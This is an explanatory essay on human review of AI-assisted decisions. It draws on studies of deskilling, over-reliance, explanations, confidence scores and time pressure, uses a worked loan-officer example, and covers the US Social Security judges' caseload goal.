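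This ought to work better than a general warning, but none of these trials compared the two, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study saw examples of the AI's predictions during introductory training, and inaccurate predictions still worsened their performance. Examples can also encourage misplaced trust. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave readers reason to trust the later ones. A vendor's demonstration that uses only successful cases could have the same effect.

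An employer also cannot assume that reviewers will discover the failures for themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly sensitive to a medicine or barely sensitive to it. The medicine worked equally well for both groups, and the physicians saw the result of each treatment. This evidence was enough to show that the classification was false, but the physicians struggled to learn from it. Feedback is much worse in many jobs; a loan officer, for example, never learns whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

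### Losing skill through use

People tend to get less practice working without a system once it is in use. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability *deskilling*. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, and the loss had many years to develop.

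The best-known evidence on AI covers a much shorter period. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

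The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

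It is hard to be sure that the AI caused the fall, because Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly choose when each doctor would start using it, and anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Workload was one such change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

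The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed.

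Later evidence makes a lasting loss of skill less likely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through more than 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, but after adjustment the rates before and after AI were not significantly different. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but did not teach them much or obviously harm their skills.

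Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Regular use may therefore make people less attentive only while it continues, which would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits. This is only partly reassuring for an organisation, because its reviewers will normally be in the same position as the Polish doctors, using the system most of the time while still being expected to notice what it misses.

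A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in detection without AI, even during continued use. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team included developers of the system, and doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that, in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a steady overall detection rate could hide a decline in the findings that matter most.

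People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Scientific American also describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the task afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, which is much of what a reviewer does.

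### What to test before appointing a reviewer

A job title is weak evidence of these abilities because it describes a group. The very experienced radiologists were the best group in the mammography experiment, but they still misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong advice. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, all six experienced doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, yet their individual detection rates before they used AI ranged from 12 to 37 per cent. Differences between their patients may explain some of that range, but an employer could not have guessed it from their titles. A certificate is also weak evidence, because all the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had completed their course, including those whom the planted errors misled.

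Qualifications still help exclude people who have no basis for judging a case, and some screening programmes also require a minimum number of readings a year. An organisation can also test reviewers' work directly.

A lender could first give candidates a set of past applications without the model's scores, to see whether they can reach sound decisions alone. It could then give them different applications with scores attached, some of them wrong, and ask for a decision on each. The sets must differ because candidates will remember files they have already judged, and because of the statistical problem that Yu and colleagues avoided. Finally, the lender could ask candidates when the model is unreliable and have them carry out an override in the software.

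The wrong scores should resemble the model's real mistakes. The lender needs test files whose correct answer is reasonably certain, such as ones where someone entered a monthly income as an annual one. Where there is no right answer, the lender first needs the criteria for a good decision that the EDPS recommends.

The lender should also count the correct scores that the candidate wrongly rejects, because someone who overrode every score would catch all the planted errors but be useless in the job. Even the ear specialists were wrong in most of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

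A test also needs far more than two planted errors, as the chest X-ray experiment illustrates. Even with twenty, a candidate who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily score anywhere from six to fourteen. A test of that size can identify somebody who accepts almost everything, but it cannot reliably rank two decent candidates. It will also overstate how well most people would do in ordinary work, because they know they are being tested and meet far more errors than usual.

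Asking candidates how much they trust AI probably isn't a good substitute. Radiologists who thought less of AI advice followed it just as much, and participants in the 2026 pilot with nurses often accepted wrong recommendations even when they trusted them less.

Reviewers' skills and the systems they review both change, so testing reviewers once, when they are appointed, is not enough. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. A lender could hide the model's scores on a small share of files each month until officers had decided them. If an officer's decisions on those files got worse while their decisions on scored files stayed the same, the scores would probably be masking a decline in the officer's own skill,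 and the officer would need more practice without them.

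## What must a reviewer be able to see?

Even a skilled loan officer cannot correct a score without knowing something about how the system arrived at it. A lender can show its officers the data the system received, the features that drove the output, the system's uncertainty, and its record of errors on similar cases. Officers may also have information of their own that never reached the system. Each kind of information helps them find a different kind of mistake.

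### One loan application

Suppose a care worker applies for a loan of €5,000. Her two part-time jobs together pay €3,000 a month, but whoever entered her details put €3,000 as her annual income. The lender's model estimates a 40 per cent chance that she will repay, and the lender normally refuses anyone below 80 per cent.

An officer who sees only the score of 40 cannot find the typing error, because many applicants who really are a bad risk get the same score. Talking to the applicant may not help either. When she says that she earns €36,000 a year, the officer may assume that the model used that figure and that the score reflects some other problem, such as missed payments on an earlier loan. If the officer can also see the raw inputs and compare them with her payslips, he can find the mistake in seconds.

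That is harder if the model uses seventy inputs, so a list of the features that lowered the score helps the officer decide where to look. If low income is at the top, they will check her income first. The list can also reveal a doubtful reason based on correct data. For example, after the officer corrects her income, the score might rise to 75, with "two employers" now the main reason it isn't higher. The model may be counting two jobs as a sign of unstable work, although she has held both for six years.

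The model might also show a range of 50 to 90 around the 75, because few of the loans used to build it went to people with two jobs. The wide range gives the officer a reason to spend more time on her file than on one with a range of 73 to 77, though it doesn't show whether 75 is too high or too low.

A record of past errors could show whether the score is too high or too low. If the lender approved a hundred earlier applicants with two jobs and scores of about 75, and 88 of them repaid, the model has probably been underrating such people. But the lender only has this record for applicants it approved, and if its officers picked the most promising ones, the record will make the whole group look safer than it is.

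People who oversee AI seem to want this kind of knowledge. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using the AI's known weaknesses to look for points it should not have awarded. These small workshops were about designing a screen and did not test whether it would help people catch more errors.

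Finally, the care worker may mention that one of her employers has offered her a full-time post from May. No display could have shown the officer this, because it was not in the data. Such soft information, which is hard to record as data, also matters in small-business lending. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information.

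What applicants write about themselves may become less useful as more applicants get help from AI. On the research page *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu, who researches information systems at Arizona State University, summarises a field experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who used a language model from 0 to 75 per cent. At 15 to 30 per cent, qualified borrowers fared better and defaults did not change. At 60 to 75 per cent, the applications were so alike that evaluators put in less effort, approved more cautiously and made worse decisions.

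### When the reviewer has the same data as the system

Showing loan officers everything the model received may still add little. A model built from the outcomes of many thousands of loans will often weigh the facts on a form more accurately than an officer working from the same form.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve an application if they expected the borrower to repay on time and to refuse it otherwise, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some specialists worked without the AI, some were shown its score as a probability, and others were told only whether the score was above a threshold. The specialists' own impressions of an application did not improve the prediction once the AI's score was known.

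Specialists who were told only whether the score was above 50 per cent did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and decided about 7 per cent faster. They were also 6 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI.

Less information helped because many specialists used the full score badly. A specialist wary of AI might refuse an applicant with a score of 55, although the score on its own favours approval. If the screen shows only "above 50", that applicant looks the same as one with a 95, and the specialist is more likely to approve both. The simpler display therefore worked by bringing specialists closer to the AI's recommendation. But it also hides the difference between 55 and 95, which would help a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors decide which files need a closer look.

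Reviewers can also believe they have extra information when they don't. Specialists who thought they had more insight than the AI were harder to influence than those who thought they had less, even though nobody's impressions added anything to the score. They did better than the others when working without AI, but they wrongly assumed that this would still be an advantage once they could see the score.

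A reviewer can get more out of the same data by reasoning about it differently. The care worker's form might list earnings of €3,000 a year and rent of €900 a month. Unless somebody programmed a check for such mismatches, the model may just produce a score from the two numbers. An officer knows that nobody on that income could pay that rent for long, and will suspect a mistake even without seeing a payslip.

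### Two field experiments in microlending

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang, used a field experiment to test whether an algorithm's reasons help people disagree with it at the right time. Evaluators assessed loan applications with limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. They first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. According to the abstract, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

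In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's main explanatory signals made evaluators' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. The collaboration led to fewer rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly more approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu gives no figures for these changes, so it is hard to tell how much they would matter to a lender.

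The most useful sign of a mistake was self-contradiction, the researchers' term for when the factors behind a recommendation do not fit together. In the care worker's case, the model might recommend refusal while highlighting low debts and a perfect repayment record. An evaluator can notice that without knowing how the model works. Evaluators also disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but those differences did not in themselves improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

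According to Lu's research page, the rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information but less valuable when their information was limited. This may be because evaluators with little information had nothing to compare the rationale with.

A second experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* by Lu and Zhang, points in the same direction and comes with figures. A microloan company gave its loan officers either 12 common items about each applicant, such as income and home ownership, or those plus another 60, including shopping habits, phone use and the places the applicant visited. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

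| Who decided, and with what | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | almost 12.8% |
| Officers with the larger set of data | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of data | 5.2% |
| Officers with the larger set of data and the AI's explained recommendations | 3.1% |

Neither the extra data nor the explanations alone let officers improve on the AI's decisions. When officers had both, they sometimes connected the new data with details they had overlooked and corrected some of the AI's mistakes. They also tended to reduce a gender bias that arose because the AI treated spending on online games, which is more common among men, as an important sign of creditworthiness.

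A lender can lower its default rate by approving fewer people, so these figures do not show how many good borrowers the officers turned away. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, and both concern microloans, so it is too early to assume explanations would have the same effect in mortgage lending or radiology.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In one experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from 324 chest X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. They sometimes saw an AI's predictions and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. In one version, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases: 15 with neither, 15 with the predictions, 15 with the history and 15 with both.

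*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving radiologists the patient's history improved their performance on average, but giving them the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

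The care worker's application shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose half of all applicants like her repay, so the odds of repayment start at 1 to 1. The officer finds a pattern in her bank statements that is three times as common among people who repay as among people who do not, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. The model uses only the same statements and also gives 75 per cent. If the officer treats this as independent evidence, they will multiply the odds by three again, get 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and approve the loan. But the model has added no new evidence, so the probability is still 75 per cent, which is below the lender's cutoff.

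Usually the overlap is only partial. Say the statements double the odds, the officer's interview with her raises them by half, and so does the credit history, which only the model has. If these three pieces of evidence are independent, the officer and the model each arrive at 3 to 1, as before. Combining all three correctly gives 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, which is 82 per cent. The officer who multiplies the two results still gets 90 per cent. This time the officer would be right to approve, but more confident than they should be.

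When the officer and the AI agree, giving the AI too little weight partly hides this error. If the statements are the only evidence, an officer who treats the model's 3 to 1 as only 2 to 1 would reach 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. But the same habit makes the officer neglect the credit history, which is new evidence.

Double counting is particularly harmful when the shared evidence is wrong. If the model rates her a bad risk because her income was recorded incorrectly, an officer who reads the same income field will reach the same conclusion and may take the agreement as confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that informative advice can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

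Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. An employer that needs a reviewer on every case does not have that choice. Training may not solve the problem either. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that attempts to train people out of this kind of double counting have had limited results.

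Telling reviewers which inputs the system uses takes less work. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information it did not use. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. A list of the algorithm's inputs helped them tell the two situations apart. Such a list would show the lender's officer that the model had not used the care worker's offer of full-time work, giving the officer a reason to depart from the score.

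### Explanations that mislead

An accurate explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. "Low income" is the true reason the care worker scored 40, and it sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan. An officer who reads it and does not check her payslips may be more confident in the wrong score than one who saw no explanation.

Jacobs and colleagues found something similar in 2021, when they asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not significantly improve the choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than they did on their own.

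Explanations do not always cause this kind of harm. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested several forms of AI assistance on 69 physicians who diagnosed chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, physicians with AI assistance were about as accurate as physicians without it, although both did worse on those cases than on others.

One form of assistance in that experiment was a saliency map, which shows where the evidence is supposed to be by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Another retrieved other X-rays with the same diagnosis, so the physician could compare them and check whether the diagnosis fit. Radiologists benefited particularly from these comparisons. A lender could try the same approach by showing loan officers a few past applicants with similar files and whether they repaid.

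### When a confidence figure helps

The EDPS recommends that systems give reviewers confidence scores as well as a clear rationale. But a confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that cases marked 80 per cent turn out right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the lender approved 500 applicants with a score of 80. If the score is calibrated, about 400 of them will repay. If only 300 do, officers who relied on the score will see 200 defaults instead of the 100 they expected. They will also have spent their time on the wrong files if they skipped applicants scored in the 80s to check those in the 60s.

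A figure can be calibrated on average and still mislead reviewers about particular groups. For example, a lender might give 400 borrowers a score of 80. Of the 300 with one job, 270 repay. Of the 100 with two jobs, 50 repay. In total, 320 of the 400 repay, which is 80 per cent, but the score is too low for borrowers with one job and far too high for those with two. The lender can find this out only by checking the groups separately, and it may have too few borrowers in some groups to be sure. As with the record of past errors, it can only check people who got a loan.

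A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If 80 per cent of all applicants repay, a model that gives everyone a score of 80 is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help an officer decide whose file to open. Calibration also does not correct errors in an applicant's data. A score of 40 may be accurate for people who earn €3,000 a year, but it would still be badly wrong for the care worker, whose file shows that income only because of a typing error.

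People also make less effort when they see confident AI predictions, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. This is sensible if the confidence is justified, because it leaves more time for doubtful cases. Otherwise, displaying the confidence encourages reviewers to relax on the files where they could catch a mistake. A lender should therefore check that confidence scores are calibrated for its own borrowers before it displays them, and again after every change to the model.

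Participants in the same experiment still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement rather than distrustful of the AI. It might help to show officers how often their own past decisions proved right, next to the model's record on the same files. A better-calibrated display would not correct this overconfidence.

### Secrecy and supplier contracts

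A lender that buys its model may be unable to give reviewers all this information. The supplier may treat the features and their weights as trade secrets, or the contract may forbid customers to test the model or discuss its errors with others. Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a model, and applicants who knew exactly how it worked could tailor their answers to it. These reasons apply less to the lender's own officers, who can agree to keep the information confidential.

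Confidentiality agreements can hinder scrutiny. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement when it offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm. Ofqual is a public regulator, and the formula hidden from Polish employment advisers belonged to a ministry, so secrecy can be a problem even without a commercial supplier.

A lender depends on its supplier more for some kinds of information than for others. Most raw inputs come from the lender's own files, although officers need to see them as the model received them, after any conversion and with any data the supplier added. The lender can compile the record of past errors itself, but that record loses much of its value if the supplier changes the model without notice. The reasons for a score and the uncertainty around it are harder to obtain without the supplier's help. The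 instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires will not supply this information, because they describe the system in general and do not explain why the care worker scored 40.

The lender has the most influence over the supplier before it signs the contract. It could ask for the main reasons behind each score, notice of every update, and permission to run its own test files and show the results to its officers. If the supplier refuses to give reasons, permission to test is still useful. The lender could submit the care worker's application twice, once with an annual income of €3,000 and once with €36,000, and see how much the score changes.

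## How much time does a review need, and how many reviewers?

A loan officer can accept a score with one click. To reject it, the officer has to find the payslips, compare them with the data the model received, perhaps phone an employer, and write down the reasons. In some offices a colleague must also approve the rejection. Disagreeing with a system therefore usually takes several times as long as agreeing with it, even when the system is clearly wrong.

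Many employers measure *average handling time*, the mean number of minutes a worker spends on a case or call. If the target is seven minutes, an officer who accepts every score after six minutes beats it. But an officer who spends half an hour correcting the care worker's income must then accept the next 23 scores in six minutes each to bring the average back to seven. The target therefore discourages disagreement, as do volume targets such as Robodebt's.

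### A staffing calculation

Suppose the lender receives 1,200 applications a day. Confirming a score properly takes 6 minutes, a justified override takes 30, and 5 per cent of the scores deserve one. Each day the officers then have 1,140 scores to confirm and 60 to override:

1,140 × 6 + 60 × 30 = 8,640 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per application

If each officer has 306 minutes a day for files, after breaks, meetings and training, the lender needs 8,640 ÷ 306 = 28.2 officers, so 29 must be at work. If one in seven is usually ill or on holiday, it must employ about 34.

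Now suppose only 12 officers are at work. Together they have 3,672 minutes, or about 3 per application, which is half the time it takes to confirm a score properly. Each officer receives 100 applications, of which five need an override. An override takes 30 minutes, so making all five takes 150 minutes and leaves 156 for the other 95 applications, or about 1 minute 40 seconds each. An officer who never overrides a score can spend about 3 minutes on every application.

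The number of officers depends heavily on the inputs. If confirming takes 10 minutes instead of 6, the lender needs 44 officers instead of 29. If 10 per cent of scores deserve an override, it needs 33. The calculation also leaves out time spent on suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. If officers spend 20 minutes on each of another 60 files before deciding that the model was right, the number rises from 29 to 31. Having two officers judge every file independently would take 57, not counting the time needed to settle their disagreements.

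Staffing based on averages also leaves officers short of time on some days. With 29 officers, each gets about 41 files a day, of which about two should be overridden. But on roughly one day in seven, an officer will get four or more of these by chance. The day's files would then take at least 342 minutes, and the officer has 306.

A lender can find out how long confirmations and overrides take by timing officers on past files. Finding out how many scores deserve an override is harder. The current override rate is a poor guide, because officers with three minutes per file will miss many mistakes. The lender would do better to have experienced officers check a random sample of files without a time limit.

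### What people do with AI advice when they are hurried

Several experiments have found that people rely more on AI under time pressure. It is less clear that they accept more of its mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent experiment, tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

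The researchers counted how often a wrong AI estimate was followed by a harmful change of mind, in which a participant moved from the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a type of DNA test, to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7 per cent each). In those cases, however, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Participants also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried.

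The difference in the size of the errors comes from only 19 cases on each side, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. The 7 per cent is also a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often participants yielded to wrong advice when they received it. On the other hand, some participants might have changed their minds on a second look even without the AI.

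The countdown did little to reduce overall accuracy when the AI was available. It raised the average error from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, and from 13.6 to 15.3 without it. A fairly good system can therefore compensate, on average, for having less time, which is useful to a busy laboratory but does not help anyone catch the system's mistakes.

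An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests how haste might interfere with catching errors. People tend to follow advice more readily when it is close to what they already thought. Time pressure weakened this tendency and increased reliance on the AI, so participants were less deterred by a large gap between the AI's estimate and their own. Such a gap is often a reviewer's first sign that something is wrong.

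In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) also found that people under time pressure relied more on the system but did not clearly accept more of its errors. They asked 129 members of the US public whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own.

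Participants changed their answers for 17.7 per cent of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8 per cent of those they saw for ten. They changed more answers after two seconds partly because their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with the system more often. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by 44 per cent after two seconds and by 31 per cent after ten, relative to their first answers. The effect of time was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

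The photographs also disappeared before participants saw the system's answer. Participants could take as long as they liked to respond, but they couldn't look at the photographs again. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a hurried first look, but provides little evidence about what happens when reviewers have to check a system's answer quickly.

Earlier results are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI tools, but some researchers now treat the link as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on these tools and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure should give the hurried group higher scores. However, Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found less reliance in time-critical situations. Even if time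 pressure does increase reliance, people who rely on a tool more often do not necessarily accept more of its errors.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from whether people see the AI's output before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier experiments with seemingly opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both cases, extra time may have helped people move away from the first answer they had, whether it was the AI's or their own. If so, a lender that shows the score first has more reason to worry about rushed reviews than one that asks for the officer's judgement first.

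Extra time has a drawback besides the cost of wages. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. They chose how long to take, so part of this may be because they spent longer on harder cases.

Time pressure can also affect reviewers after it ends. In an experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants alternated between working with and without time pressure. Once they had worked under pressure, they performed much the same after it was lifted as they had under it. If a lender rushes its officers through a busy December, they may still skim cases in January.

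None of these experiments compares giving reviewers three minutes with giving them seven to check a file full of documents. A pathologist can form an impression of an image in ten seconds, but a loan officer has to open the payslips to form any impression of whether the recorded income is right. Lack of time probably does more harm in jobs like the loan officer's, where the evidence that the system is wrong isn't on the first screen.

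### Fatigue and long runs of correct outputs

In the staffing example, an officer sees on average 19 correct scores for each wrong one. If only one score in 200 were wrong, an officer with 41 files a day would see a wrong score about once a week. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are this rare and describes the effect as well documented in people who supervise machines.

The laboratory evidence on AI advice is weaker than it looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which all the readers saw the same opening run of correct suggestions, so nobody can tell how much of their later trust came from that run.

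Field data on rare errors come from breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' original screening decisions with readings in a study where cancers were much more common. Without AI, the study radiologists detected a much larger share of the cancers than the original readers and flagged many more healthy women. Radiologists who expect to find almost nothing may need stronger evidence before they flag an image. But the study readers also lacked earlier images of the same women and knew their answers would not affect any patient's care, so the difference cannot be attributed to rarity alone.

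When the study's radiologists had AI support, their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. They flagged fewer healthy women, but the share of cancers they detected also fell, by 7 per cent. People may shorten their checks because a system is helping them, so an employer cannot assume that reviewers will use all the time it gives them.

Evidence on tiredness at work is even less direct. Workload at the Polish colonoscopy clinics rose just as they began using AI, so nobody can separate the two effects. A 2023 survey of call centres in four countries, cited in a report on Kaiser's nurses by the news organisation The Markup, found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. The survey did not measure how many mistakes they made.

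An employer cannot determine from any of this how many hours a reviewer should work before stopping. A lender could look for fatigue in its own records by comparing override rates early and late in a shift, if files arrive in no particular order.

To keep screeners alert during long runs of uneventful work, airports use software that inserts fictitious weapons or other threats into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments. The screener learns at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. A lender could plant wrong scores among real files, although each one would take time that an officer could have spent on an applicant.

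### The annual goal for disability judges

The US Social Security Administration employs about 1,350 administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people who were denied disability benefits. The agency has had to defend its caseload goal for these judges to auditors and in court. The judges review decisions made by officials rather than software, but they face the same choice as reviewers of automated decisions between a quick answer and a thorough one.

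In 2007 the agency had a large backlog, and its chief judge told the other judges to each issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year. The agency said it had used past figures and consulted some regional managers to set this range, but it kept no record of the analysis, according to *Social Security Disability* (2021), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials recalled that most judges were already reaching 500. GAO found that only 34 to 43 per cent had done so in each of the three preceding years, although its figures included judges who had worked only part of the year.

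The average case file then grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020, while the goal stayed the same. A judge with 500 cases and 230 working days would have had to get through about 360 pages a day in 2008 and more than 2,000 in 2020. Agency officials said judges had found efficient ways to review large files, but some judges told GAO they could not skim, because a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes might decide a case.

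The counting rules also discouraged extra investigation. If new evidence made a second hearing necessary, the judge had to hold it but got credit for only one case. A dismissal because the claimant failed to turn up also counted as one case.

In 2019, 81 per cent of the judges available full-time met the goal, but 18 per cent did in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. GAO surveyed judges in six offices, and 47 of the 54 who replied said the goal was too high. Those offices do not represent the whole country, and judges have an interest in a lower target. But judges had complained about similar goals long before. In GAO's *Many Administrative Law Judges Oppose Productivity Initiatives* (1989), 34 per cent of those surveyed believed the quality of their decisions had deteriorated.

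The agency enforced its expectations mainly through conversations, formal orders and limits on working from home. From 2008 to 2020 it also reprimanded 48 judges for reasons related to productivity, and removed two of them.

The judges' union and some of its members sued, arguing that the goal interfered with judges' independence, which federal law protects (Justia, *Ass'n of Admin. Law Judges v. Colvin*, 2015). According to Courthouse News, the suit claimed that some judges awarded benefits because this was "easier and less time-intensive" than refusing them. The union's president, himself a judge, said he had never done so and could not name a judge who had.

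If the claim was true, time pressure made these judges more likely to overturn the earlier refusal, whereas a hurried loan officer is more likely to leave the model's decision alone. In both jobs, people under time pressure tend to choose the answer that takes less work, so an employer needs to know which answer that is.

The trial court dismissed the case because a law on federal employment disputes left it without jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, in a January 2015 opinion by Judge Posner. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Independence and Decisional Autonomy*, Posner accepted that a higher quota would at some point lead people to spend less time on their work, but not that this compromised the judges' independence. The courts never decided whether 500 cases a year was reasonable.

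Agencies can manage such work without individual goals. GAO looked at the three agencies with the most judges of this kind after Social Security, and none set a number of cases for each judge. The Department of Labor considered such a goal unrealistic because its cases vary so much. However, the health department's judges generally have to decide Medicare appeals within 90 days, which can also create pressure.

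The agency has since eased some of the pressure without dropping the goal. In 2022 it agreed with the union to limit how many potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, a judge must hear in one day. It also stopped making permission to work from home depend on the number of hearings scheduled. According to GAO, by August 2024 the agency had too few cases for most judges to reach 500 and was not holding them to that number, but it still considered the number reasonable and saw no need to review it.

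### Fifteen minutes on the phone

A time limit can matter even if the employer denies having one. Advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care company, answer patients' calls and decide what care they need. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, or summoned them to performance meetings. They said call time also affected their monthly scores.

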